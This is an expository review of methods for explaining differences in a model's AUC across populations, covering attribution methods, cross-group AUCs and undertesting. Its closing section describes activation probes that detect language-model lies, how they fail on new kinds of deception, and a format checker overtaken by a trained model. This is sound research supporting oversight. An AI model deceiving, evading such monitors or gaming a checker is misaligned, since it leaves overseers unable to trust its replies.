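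Lyu and colleagues tested these methods on three medical datasets after changing the effects of randomly chosen features. They measured how well each method ranked changed features above unchanged ones, using an AUC over features instead of patients. When only a few features had changed, SGShift-K had average AUCs of 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the best alternative on each test. SGShift-K also did well when more than 60% of the features had changed, although it is designed for cases where few have.

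SGShift-K was also applied to real data on COVID-19 hospitalizations before and after the Omicron variant appeared. Respiratory failure ranked first among the features, with a negative coefficient, so it was less strongly associated with hospitalization after Omicron. This fits other evidence that Omicron infects lung cells less effectively than the earlier Delta variant.

Their other example is a model that used the activity of 1,000 genes in one kind of immune cell to identify people with lupus, an autoimmune disease. Its AUC was 1.0 among 149 people of European ancestry and 0.84 among 107 people of Asian ancestry. SGShift-K selected six genes, all with negative coefficients, and earlier genetic studies provide plausible explanations for them. These explanations are weaker evidence than the tests with known changes, because researchers can often find a plausible story for a gene after a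 method selects it. Lyu and colleagues say that SGShift detects differences in prediction and is not designed to find biological causes.

SGShift doesn't measure how much each changed feature lowers the AUC. With enough data, it should flag the weakened feature in Nieboer and colleagues' simulation, even though there is no AUC gap. An analyst can check the effect on AUC by applying the correction and recalculating it on held-out cases from Q.

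### Regression on the AUC itself

Dodd and Pepe (2003), in *Semi-parametric Regression for the Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, model the AUC directly. Each observation in their regression is a pair of one positive and one negative case, coded 1 if the positive has the higher score and 0 otherwise. A simple version is

log[AUC / (1 − AUC)] = β₀ + β₁ × hospital + β₂ × view,

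where the hospital is 0 for P and 1 for Q, and the view is 0 for a front X-ray and 1 for a side X-ray. The quantity AUC / (1 − AUC) is the AUC odds. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 on front views and 0.70 on side views at both hospitals, and Q takes more side views. The AUC odds are 5.67 and 2.33, so side views multiply them by 0.41. Once the regression includes the view, the hospital term has no effect, and we can conclude that views explain the difference between the hospitals.

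For features such as age, Dodd and Pepe pair only cases with similar values. Allowing larger differences within a pair gives more pairs and greater precision, but makes the results depend more on the regression having the right form. Because the pairs share cases, the standard errors from ordinary logistic regression are wrong, so they recommend the bootstrap. With two tests and no other variables, their method reduces to the standard comparison of AUCs by DeLong and colleagues.

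Dodd and Pepe studied a device that diagnoses hearing loss from the ear's response to pairs of sounds. They found that the device performed better on ears with more severe loss, and that some of its adjustable settings strongly affected performance. A hospital that sees mostly mild hearing loss should therefore expect a lower AUC than one that sees more severe cases, even with the same device.

This regression explains the AUC gap among *similar* cases, which may not be the gap we want to explain. In the earlier example where age was the only predictor, any two patients of the same age get the same score, so the AUC among them is 0.5 at both hospitals. Adjusting for age makes the gap disappear, but it also removes all of the score's ability to rank patients.

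An exact formula in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) keeps every pair by sorting the negatives into kinds. Suppose 20% of negatives in P have another lung disease and the rest are healthy. The score has an AUC of 0.90 against healthy negatives and 0.70 against diseased ones, so its overall AUC is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86. In Q, 60% of negatives have another disease and the two AUCs are 0.88 and 0.65, so the overall AUC is 0.742. The drop of 0.118 has three parts:

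- more diseased negatives: (0.6 − 0.2) × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.080
- worse ranking against healthy negatives: 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.88) = 0.008
- worse ranking against diseased negatives: 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.65) = 0.030.

This needs no causal graph or regression, but it only divides the drop by kind of negative case, and the ranking could have worsened because either the positives or the negatives changed.

### When the data are wrong

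A feature can also shift because a system records it incorrectly. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software failed to match some users to their listening history and entered zeros. The recorded feature can shift the same way in both cases, but only the first affects how many people leave.

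The researchers simulated both situations and tried to estimate the model's performance without knowing the new outcomes. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, while optimal transport assumes that only the recorded features have changed. Optimal transport matches each new case to similar old cases, keeping the total distance as small as possible, and copies their outcomes. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity.

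| What really changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People listened less** | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| **Matching failed** | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| **Both** | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, and worse than assuming no change when it didn't. This is a problem for Decker and colleagues' attribution method, which combines optimal transport with Shapley values to work without outcomes from Q. The method suits cases like a dirty camera lens, which changes the image but not the object in front of it, but is less suitable when the population itself may have changed. *ShapShift* (2026) aims only to explain changes in a model's predictions, which can change a lot without becoming less accurate.

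Leest and colleagues propose keeping a log of faults, such as which matches failed. They reproduce the faults on old cases with known outcomes, and reweight those cases to resemble the current population. They then calculate a performance measure, such as the AUC, with and without each fault, and the difference estimates the gain from repairing it. When they simulated missing data in 12 datasets, the average error in the estimated AUC gain was 0.004, compared with 0.016 when assuming that repairs make no difference. In the music example, one fault affected many users but repairing it would have gained little, so the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. The main tests assumed that engineers had already identified every fault correctly, which is optimistic for a real system.

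### How the methods would explain the same gap

Suppose 20% of patients are old in P and 60% are old in Q. In both populations, 80% of old patients and 20% of young patients have a diabetes diagnosis, so the diagnosis is more common in Q (56%) than in P (32%). A model makes mistakes on 30% of patients with the diagnosis and 10% of patients without it, regardless of age. Its error rate is 16.4% in P and 21.2% in Q, a difference of 4.8 percentage points.

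If we resample Q to match P's ages, the diagnosis rate also returns to 32% and the whole difference disappears. Matching the diagnosis rate instead also removes the difference, so a Shapley calculation based on matching gives 2.4 points each to age and diagnosis. With a causal graph in which age affects diabetes, Zhang and colleagues' method gives all 4.8 points to age, because the diagnosis rate among patients of the same age hasn't changed. Both results are correct, but the first treats the two features as equally good explanations of the gap, while the second identifies where the change began.

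The 2.4-point split also assumes that we match both features jointly. Wu and colleagues match one feature after another, which can overshoot when the features are related. If we matched the diagnosis rate in this example and then reweighted the result to match age, the diagnosis rate would fall to 19%, below the 32% in P.

Now suppose a prescription has also become a weaker sign of disease in Q. The table shows how each method would handle the two changes, assuming it has enough data and the analyst treats age as a baseline variable.

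| Method | Older patients with more diagnoses | Weaker prescription | Measure it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wu and colleagues** | Split between age and diagnosis | Unexplained | AUC |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | Age | The outcome mechanism as a whole | Average loss |
| **Feng and colleagues** | The baseline term | The prescription | Average loss |
| **Lyu and colleagues** | Not covered | The prescription | Fit to outcomes in Q |
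| **Dodd and Pepe** | Age, if the AUC differs by age | The hospital term | AUC among similar cases |

Zhang and colleagues' method could be extended to the AUC. The Shapley calculation needs only one number for each combination of changes, so we could use the reweighted AUC from the previous section, although it would be less stable than a reweighted average loss. Feng and colleagues' method is harder to extend because it compares losses within groups of similar patients, while the AUC compares pairs of patients, many of them from different groups. They leave the AUC to future work.

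## Do equal AUCs in every group show that a predictor is stable?

Equal AUCs in every group don't show that a predictor is stable. A hospital might find that a score has the same AUC among men and women, or among patients at two sites. But each AUC measures only how well the score ranks that group's positives above its own negatives. If the hospital puts everyone on one list, it also ranks positives from one group against negatives from the other, and many of those pairs can be in the wrong order even when both AUCs are high. The AUCs can also be equal because of who is missing from the data, or because the hospital compared the wrong groups.

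### Ranking two groups on one list

Suppose a heart attack score runs from 1 to 4, and people who rarely see a doctor score one point lower than people with the same outcome who see one often.

| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent visitors (P)** | half score 4, half score 3 | half score 3, half score 2 |
| **Rare visitors (Q)** | half score 3, half score 2 | half score 2, half score 1 |

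The AUC is 0.875 in both groups, but it only compares positives with negatives from the same group. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) defines the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, to compare them across groups. xAUC(P,Q) is the probability that a random positive from P scores above a random negative from Q. Here it is 1, because every positive in P scores above every negative in Q. But xAUC(Q,P) is only 0.5, so a rare visitor who is about to have a heart attack has no better than an even chance of ranking above a frequent visitor who is not.

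If the score has the same distribution in both groups among cases with the same outcome, the two within-group AUCs and the two cross-group AUCs must all be equal. So if the cross-group AUCs differ from each other, covariate stability fails, even if the within-group AUCs are equal.

The AUC of the whole list is a weighted sum of the within-group and cross-group AUCs:

pooled AUC = Σ a_g × b_h × AUC(g,h),

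where the sum runs over every pair of groups g and h, including g = h. The weight a_g is the share of all positives who belong to group g, b_h is the share of all negatives who belong to group h, and AUC(g,h) compares positives from g with negatives from h. If each group supplies half the positives and half the negatives, the pooled AUC in the example is (0.875 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.875) / 4, or about 0.81. Other mixes give very different results.

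| Share of positives from P | Share of negatives from P | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 0.81 |
| **80%** | 20% | 0.94 |
| **20%** | 80% | 0.64 |

The score and its AUC within each group are the same in every row. Giving one group higher scores raises the pooled AUC in the second row, where that group contains most of the positives, and lowers it in the third, where that group contains relatively few of them. A pooled AUC can therefore be well above or well below the AUC in every group.

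For more than two groups, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) compares each group's positives with the combined negatives of all the other groups, and each group's negatives with their combined positives. This gives two numbers per group instead of one for every pair of groups.

### Equal AUCs in real scores

Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on data about 6,167 defendants from the COMPAS dataset, using features such as age and prior arrests, and computed cross-group AUCs for its score. The score predicts good outcomes, so a positive is someone who did not reoffend within two years, and a negative is someone who committed a violent offense.

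| Positives (did not reoffend) | Negatives (reoffended) | AUC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | Black | 0.737 | 0.011 |
| **White** | White | 0.701 | 0.018 |
| **Black** | White | 0.604 | 0.023 |
| **White** | Black | 0.813 | 0.018 |

The within-group AUCs differ by 0.036, which is about 1.7 standard errors and not significant at the 5% level. The score seems slightly better for Black defendants, if there is a difference. The cross-group AUCs differ by 0.209, about seven standard errors. In 81% of comparisons between a white defendant who did not reoffend and a Black defendant who did, the score ranked the white defendant as safer. When the non-reoffender was Black and the reoffender was white, it ranked the non-reoffender as safer only 60% of the time. Kallus and Zhou found 15 white reoffenders whom the score ranked as safer than nearly all the Black defendants who did not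 reoffend. A second model, trained to rank well, had almost the same cross-group AUCs (0.599 and 0.827), so the gap is not specific to logistic regression.

This result is relevant to the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS. Northpointe pointed out that equal scores meant equal reoffending rates, and it also cited similar AUCs for Black and white defendants, which it called "accuracy equity". But ProPublica's complaint was about one set of risk labels applied to everyone, so Northpointe could not answer it with AUCs calculated separately for each race.

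The Framingham heart study is an even clearer example, because Kallus and Zhou's score for coronary heart disease had an AUC of 0.768 for both men and women. But the score ranked men who developed the disease above women who did not 79.5% of the time, and women who developed it above men who did not 73.7% of the time. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors.

However, an accurate score can still produce a cross-group gap. If men really are at higher risk, an accurate score will be higher for men on average, and many men who stay healthy will also score high. Women who fall ill will then rank below healthy men more often than men who fall ill rank below healthy women. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling this gap unfair assumes that people with the same outcome should be equally likely to be misranked, whatever their group's overall risk. This assumption is close to separation, which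 conflicts with sufficiency when prevalence differs between groups.

They also tested a way to remove the gap. They adjusted one group's scores along a curve that preserved the order within the group, choosing the curve that brought the cross-group AUCs together. On the COMPAS data, those AUCs became 0.724 and 0.716, and the pooled AUC fell only slightly, from 0.743 to 0.730. But the adjustment treats equal scores differently according to race, which may be illegal for a court or a bank.

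### How a change in the mix can reverse a comparison

The score with the higher AUC in every group may not be the better choice, because it can still do worse at ranking people from different groups. Suppose two groups have the same prevalence, and score A has an AUC of 0.90 in each while score B has 0.85. Score A tends to be much higher in one group than in the other, so its cross-group AUCs are 1.00 and 0.40, while B's are both 0.85.

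| Share of the smaller group | Pooled AUC of A | Pooled AUC of B |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| **10%** | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| **50%** | 0.80 | 0.85 |

When the smaller group makes up more than about 15% of the population, B ranks the whole list better than A does, even though A ranks better within each group.

A similar reversal can happen when the mix of negative cases changes. As *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* shows, if one score's AUC is 0.05 higher than another's against one kind of negative and 0.10 lower against a second kind, its overall AUC is lower once the second kind makes up more than 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or a third, of negatives. The paper also describes a checker that scored whether a language model's answers to math problems were in the required format. The researchers measured the checker's AUC against full success, which required more than the right format.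 At first, 16% of the unsuccessful answers had the right format, and the AUC was 0.919. After the language model was trained further, 96% of them did, and the AUC fell to 0.506. The checker still ranked successes above badly formatted answers almost perfectly (0.995), but hardly any badly formatted answers remained.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, study how to establish that one score beats another in *every* mix of a fixed set of groups. They assume that each group stays the same internally and only its share of the population changes. Let q_g be the share of group g, π_g its prevalence, and p the overall prevalence. Let d_gh be A's AUC minus B's AUC when we compare positives from g with negatives from h. The difference between the pooled AUCs is then

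A's lead = Σ q_g q_h π_g (1 − π_h) d_gh / [p(1 − p)].

A's lead is a ratio of two quadratic forms, because every term in the numerator and the expanded denominator contains a product of two shares. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator determines which score is ahead.

With two groups of equal prevalence, A doesn't lose in any mix as long as it doesn't lose within either group and its average cross-group loss is at most √(d₁₁ × d₂₂), where d₁₁ and d₂₂ are its leads within the groups. In the example, A leads by 0.05 within each group, so the limit is 0.05, but its average cross-group loss is 0.15.

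Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that running this test on every pair of groups is not sufficient. Their counterexample has three groups, and half the cases in each are positive.

- **Score A** gives negatives 4 and positives 5 in the first group, 8 and 9 in the second, and 12 and 13 in the third. It is perfect within each group, but between groups it only reflects which group a case belongs to.
- **Score B** gives every negative 0. It gives a positive 1 with probability 17/24 and −1 otherwise, so its AUC is 17/24, or 0.708, in every mix.

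A's pooled AUC is ½ + ½ × Σq_g². This is 1 in a single group and at least 0.75 in any mix of two groups, so A's AUC is higher than B's in all of these cases. But in an equal mix of all three groups, the sum of the squared shares is 1/3 and A's AUC is 0.667, which is lower than B's. The same construction works with any larger number of groups, so A can have the higher AUC in every mix that leaves out at least one group and still have the lower AUC when all groups are present.

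They also prove that deciding whether one score wins in every mix is coNP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in all cases as the number of groups grows. An exact calculation is feasible for a handful of groups. With more groups, an analyst can test a grid of mixes, such as all those whose shares are multiples of 1/m, and then bound A's lead in the mixes between grid points. If A's smallest lead on the grid is γ and its largest lead within a single group is b, its smallest lead in any mix is at least (mγ − b) / (m − 1). With m = 40, γ = 0.010 and b = 0.10, this bound is 0.0077, so A wins in every mix. If the bound is negative and no grid point shows a reversal, the test can't determine whether A wins in every mix.

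### Sixty-six reversals among uncertainty measures

Movahhedrad and colleagues applied their audit to 11,019 answers from Stable LM 2 12B, a language model, on four tasks: multiple-choice exams, questions about a story, math problems and trivia. Other researchers had already scored every answer with 35 measures of uncertainty, each intended to predict whether the answer was wrong. For each of the 595 pairs of measures, the audit used half of the answers to pick a winner and the other half to check the result.

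In the second half of the data, one measure beat the other within all four tasks in 239 pairs, but some mix of the tasks reversed the result in 66 of these. For example, the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer beat a measure of agreement in meaning between several sampled answers by at least 0.014 in every task and by 0.080 in an equal mix. It trailed by 0.079 in the mix that the researchers had chosen from the first half of the data. A much smaller shift from the equal mix, moving about 17% of the population from some tasks to others, was enough to put it behind by 0.01.

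This is probably because many measures run on different scales in different tasks. A long math solution is less probable, word for word, than a one-word trivia answer, whether or not it is correct. For the median measure, the largest KS distance between any two tasks was 0.79.

The researchers then replaced each score with its rank among scores for the same task, using the first half of the data to set the ranks. This gave each measure nearly the same distribution in all four tasks, and the median KS distance fell to 0.08. The ranking within each task did not change, but all 66 reversals disappeared.

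To see why, suppose two groups have equal prevalence and a score has the same overall distribution in both. The average of its two cross-group AUCs then equals the average of its two within-group AUCs, so a score with a higher AUC than another within both groups also has a higher average cross-group AUC. In the earlier example, aligning A's scores would raise its average cross-group AUC from 0.70 to 0.90. The weights are more complicated when prevalence differs, but Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that a score with the higher AUC within every group still has the higher AUC in every mix of the groups.

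Alignment by ranking within tasks erases useful differences between tasks. If the language model gets most math problems wrong and most trivia questions right, a good measure should be higher for math, but that difference is lost. Alignment also doesn't help when each measure is better at some tasks than at others. With alignment, the number of pairs whose order depended on the mix fell only from 422 to 347.

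The count of 66 also depends on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. For the story questions, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. Of the 62 such reversals in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three definitions of correctness the researchers tried. In a separate test, they compared four measures for predicting an image classifier's mistakes on distorted photographs. Comparing every pair of measures at three levels of distortion gave 18 comparisons. When they grouped the distortions into four families, one of the two measures won in every family in 15 comparisons, and each time it also won in every mix. When they treated the 15 types of distortion separately, one measure won for every type in 14 comparisons. In 10 of those, the same measure won in every mix. In one, it lost by at least 0.05 in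 some mix, and the other three remained unresolved. Reversals can happen, but they are not the usual result, so an analyst has to check for them in each case.

### When within-group AUCs are enough

None of this matters if nobody compares cases from different groups. Suppose two hospitals use the same score, and each has a heart clinic that sees that hospital's highest-scoring patients. Patients at one hospital never compete with patients at the other, so a cross-group AUC measures a comparison that no one makes. Movahhedrad and colleagues agree that the average of the within-group AUCs is the right measure in this situation. The pooled AUC would be misleading because it could be higher just because the score reflects which hospital has sicker patients.

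But even without a shared list, a shared cutoff indirectly compares patients across groups, as when both hospitals refer everyone who scores 3 or more. In the example with scores from 1 to 4, this cutoff catches every positive in P but only half of those in Q, and it wrongly flags half of the negatives in P but none in Q. Within-group AUCs are sufficient only if each group has its own places and its own cutoff. Hospitals in different cities often meet both conditions, but men and women at the same hospital seldom do.

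### Why the best model can have unequal AUCs

Even where within-group AUCs are the right measure, equal AUCs are weak evidence that a model works well for both groups. Pfohl and colleagues examined the best possible model under several kinds of difference between groups. They found none under which that model was guaranteed to perform equally well in every group, because some groups are harder to predict than others.

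Suppose the best achievable AUC with the same features is 0.85 for one group and 0.75 for another. A model that reaches both limits still has an AUC gap of 0.10. A model with an AUC of 0.75 in both groups has no gap, but its predictions for the first group are much worse than the features allow. The transfer gap would show this, because a model trained on the first group alone would do much better there.

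Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlling for differences between groups. The analyst chooses a variable, which determines what the comparison tests, and reweights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in one group. The analyst then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group.

| Variable | If no difference remains | When to expect this |
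|---|---|---|
| **Features** | Case mix explains the gap | Covariate shift |
| **Outcome** | Prevalence explains the gap | Label shift, if the model does not use group membership |
| **Score** | The distribution of risk explains the gap | The model is the best possible for each group |

They applied this to US census data, with racial and ethnic groups as the populations. Differences in features explained much of the variation in performance for a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not for one that predicted enrollment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people with the same recorded features had different chances of being enrolled, depending on their group.

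A model can pass this check and still perform poorly. Under covariate shift, a model that ignores group membership makes the same errors on people with the same features, whatever their group. If it fits poorly in a region where most members of one group fall, controlling for features will make the group's poor results look like an effect of case mix. Collecting more data from that group could have fixed them.

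### Who gets into the data

So far we have assumed that the data represent the groups fairly. Pfohl and colleagues also consider selection bias, where a case's chance of entering the data depends on its features, its outcome or its group. They ask whether a model that is best for each group in the selected data is still right for the full population.

| Selection depends on | Predicted risks in the full population |
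|---|---|
| **Features or group only** | Correct |
| **Outcome only** | Wrong, but equal scores still mean equal risk in every group |
| **Outcome, and also features or group** | Wrong, and equal scores may mean different risks in different groups |

Within-group AUCs can miss the bias in the last row completely. Suppose a dataset includes all the negatives and every positive from P, but only a random half of the positives from Q. This changes Q's prevalence but not the distribution of features within each outcome, so the AUC in Q is the same as in the full population. But a model that uses group as a feature will estimate odds for Q that are half what they should be, so it will give a patient from Q with a true risk of 50% a predicted risk of 33%. Patients from Q will then rank too low on a shared list. The cross-group AUCs would differ, but an analyst could easily attribute this to a lower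 rate of disease in Q, since the disease appears less common there in the data.

No test on the selected data alone can settle the question. The analyst has to know how cases entered the dataset or find a sample that was selected differently.

### Missing diagnoses

Many medical datasets include all patients but miss some diagnoses. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that researchers often label a patient negative if no doctor ordered the relevant test. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's positives are mislabeled as negative.

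Missed diagnoses can push the measured AUC in either direction. Suppose a group has 100 positives and 900 negatives, and the true AUC is 0.80. On average, the higher-scoring half of the positives rank above 95% of the negatives, and the lower-scoring half rank above 65%. Suppose also that doctors miss 50 of the positives.

| Positives that doctors miss | AUC if the data leave them out | AUC if the data label them negative |
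|---|---|---|
| **A random half** | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| **The lower-scoring half** | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If doctors miss patients at random, the measured AUC falls slightly, because ranking those patients highly counts as a mistake. But doctors do not choose whom to test at random. If they test people who look ill, and the score relies on the same signs, the diagnosed patients are the ones the score can identify most easily. The measured AUC is then far higher than the true AUC, and the score may appear to work best in the group that doctors test least. If this raised one group's measured AUC to 0.95, that group would match a fully tested group with a true AUC of 0.95, although their true AUCs differ by 0.15.

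Missing diagnoses also affect what a model learns. Chang and colleagues studied this in three situations, using simulated patients whose true condition they knew. They trained models on the flawed labels and tested them on the true ones, so they could measure the harm to each group, which a hospital with only the flawed labels could not do.

- When the groups had the same features and the same risks, undertesting one of them caused no gap. The model could not tell the groups apart, so it made the same errors on both.
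- When one group had riskier features, the result depended on which group went untested. Undertesting the high-risk group widened the gaps in both AUC and cross-group AUC, because most positives belonged to it. Undertesting the low-risk group left the AUC gap at no more than 0.01, and the cross-group gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, close to its level with perfect labels.
- When the same features meant different risks in each group, gaps grew as the groups became less alike and as testing became less equal. An exception in theory is when doctors in each group always test the patients at highest true risk first, since the order of the patients is then still correct.

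The simulations assumed that the features could separate positives from negatives perfectly, which is rarely true of real diseases. The sizes of the gaps therefore matter less than the conditions that produced them.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether testing rates differ. In MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, they compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The two groups may have come to the hospital with different complaints, so this difference doesn't prove undertesting, but it is a good reason to find out how a dataset defines a negative before trusting a comparison of AUCs.

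### Groups that nobody named

An analyst can only compare the groups that someone thought to record. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) follows common practice by comparing a model's AUC by race, age, sex and type of insurance. It finds a largest gap of 0.030 and concludes that no correction is needed because every gap is below 0.05. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of such audits, lists three possible explanations for a clean result, all of which would produce the same output: there is no disparity, the audit covered the wrong features, or the affected group was too small for the test to detect anything.

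Some methods search for groups automatically. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognize an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Among groups defined by recorded information, such as sex, age or the angle of the X-ray, AUCs ranged from 0.82 to about 0.90. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups, whose AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. Some of these groups had an obvious common feature, such as a side view or a pacemaker, but others did not. Two groups that both had many images with medical devices had sensitivities of 0.39 and 0.15, and the recorded information could not explain the difference.

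The AUC results are weaker than the range suggests, because only the group with an AUC of 0.67 differed significantly from the rest. The clustering also used the model's predictions, and the model classified nearly every image in that group as positive. Images with similar scores are hard to rank, so grouping them partly by score will produce some low AUCs even if the model has no particular weakness.

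Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, use a decision tree to search for groups. At each step, the method selects the feature along which predicted and actual risks diverge most, and splits the patients on that feature if the divergence is significant in a permutation test corrected for the number of features. This controls false alarms better than picking the worst-looking group. However, the method mainly tests calibration, and they warn that results for small groups may not hold up in new data.

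### Searching for the worst case

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents a method for estimating how badly a model would perform on the worst possible subpopulation of a given size, without having to define that subpopulation in advance. The analyst can also specify what is allowed to change. For example, the analyst can estimate how the model would perform if doctors ordered tests differently for the same kinds of patients.

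1. Choose the variables that may change (whether a doctor ordered the test) and those that must keep their distribution (the patient's demographics and whether they have the disease).
2. Choose the size of the subpopulation, such as 40% of patients.
3. Train a model to predict the loss, such as the error rate, from both sets of variables.
4. Among patients with the same fixed characteristics, select the 40% with the highest predicted loss. Because this takes the same share of every kind of patient, the fixed characteristics keep their distribution.
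5. Average the loss over the selected patients, using their actual losses to correct errors in the predicted ones. Make the predictions for each part of the data with models trained on the other parts.

Suppose that among otherwise similar patients, 10% had the test. The model is wrong for 30% of them and for 10% of the rest, so its overall error rate is 12%. The worst 40% of patients consists of everyone who had the test and a third of the others. A quarter of this group had the test, and the model's error rate in it is 15%. This figure estimates the error rate at a hospital that orders the test two and a half times as often.

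Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, using 10,000 held-out emergency patients from one hospital. Doctors there ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients, while doctors at a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. In the first hospital's data, the worst-case 39% of patients had a test rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on them was about the same as its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which was well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval. Sepsis and test orders were less closely linked in the smaller worst-case groups. The researchers concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, but that even doubling the test rate would reduce its accuracy only slightly.

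This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two hospitals in the same network. High accuracy is also easy to reach here, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time. The researchers also needed the second hospital's test rate to choose which subpopulation size to examine. Without that rate, the method gives a curve of worst cases for different subpopulation sizes, and the analyst has to judge which are realistic.

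The method can only change how common the situations in the data are, so data from an emergency department can't show how a model will do in intensive care. Small subpopulations also need a lot of data, because the variance formula divides by the square of the subpopulation's share. Going from the worst 40% to the worst 4% could make the standard error about ten times larger. The model that predicts losses may also underestimate losses for a rare group with very bad results, which would make the worst case look better than it is.

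Like DISDE, the method needs a loss that we can calculate for each patient separately, so it does not give a worst-case AUC. An analyst could calculate the AUC within the group the method selects, but another group of the same size might have a lower AUC.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) sets the worst acceptable loss and finds the size above which every subpopulation stays within it, rather than fixing the size and estimating the loss. A result of 15%, for example, would mean that the model performs acceptably in any subpopulation that makes up more than 15% of patients. This guarantee covers combinations of characteristics that no one would have thought to list, but only those that can be expressed with the chosen variables, and it doesn't extend to smaller groups.

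A low AUC in the worst-performing group also doesn't show that a better model is possible. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the best achievable performance differs between groups, so it is hard even to say which group is worst served. The group with the lowest AUC may already be close to its limit, while another with a higher AUC has more room to improve. The study compared several ways of training medical models to do better on their worst group, and none was consistently better than ordinary training on everyone.

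## Do detectors that read a language model's internal states work on new kinds of data?

These detectors usually work less well on new kinds of data, and sometimes no better than chance. How much worse they do depends heavily on how the new data differ from the training data.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, uses 8,192 numbers per token at each layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To build a lie detector, researchers collect a model's replies, label each one as honest or a lie, average the activations over the reply's tokens and fit a classifier, often a logistic regression. The regression's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a reply by its position along that direction. Lies are the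 positives, and the populations are kinds of lie, subject areas or tasks. Other probes detect wrong answers in the same way.

### From one kind of lie to others

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four language models, using replies from a public collection called Liars' Bench. In the training data, a prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a simple statement was true. On statements held out of training, the probes had an average AUC of 0.99. The researchers then tested them on three other kinds of lie without retraining:

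- **Self-description:** the model claims the opposite of how it normally describes itself, such as being selfish.
- **Denied knowledge:** a user states a harmful aim and asks whether the model knows an answer, and the model denies knowledge it has shown elsewhere.
- **Wrong choice:** the model picks a different option from the one it picks under neutral conditions.

The table gives the AUCs of probes with full access to the model and 3,000 training examples. A dash means the collection has no such data for that model.

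| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-description** | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |
| **Denied knowledge** | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| **Denied knowledge, denials only** | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
| **Wrong choice** | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |

The average is 0.67. Self-description lies most resemble the training data, because the prompt can also tell the model to lie, and they have the smallest loss on Llama.

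The third row includes only replies that deny knowledge, whether or not the denial is true. For Qwen, this lowers the AUC from 0.87 to 0.62. In the full dataset, 540 of Qwen's 571 lies are denials, but only 47 of its 2,000 honest replies are, so a probe can do well just by detecting phrases like "I don't know". For Mistral, 65% of the honest replies are denials too, and the AUC hardly changes.

For probes that read the hidden layers, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 examples raised the AUC on the original kind of lie by 0.05 to 0.07 but lowered the average AUC on new kinds by 0.015 to 0.028. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes became too specialized. Performance on new kinds still improved in 4 of the 11 combinations of model and test set. Many of the extra examples were further replies about the same few hundred statements, so this is a weak test of adding more varied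 data. Making the probes 25 times larger raised the average AUC on new kinds of lie by 0.030.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for Llama on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. The average AUC was 0.983 on the dataset a probe was trained on and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 cross-dataset AUCs were below 0.5. The choice of layer also mattered. When trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, a probe on the middle layer had an AUC of 0.936 on denied knowledge, but a probe on an earlier layer had an AUC of 0.109.

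With a fixed cutoff, even the better of these two probes caught none of the 139 lies about knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues had set the cutoff so that the probe flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

### Is the new data harder, or has the probe learned the wrong direction?

Goyal and colleagues call the performance drop the "transfer gap." We also need a probe trained on the new lies to tell whether they are harder to detect.

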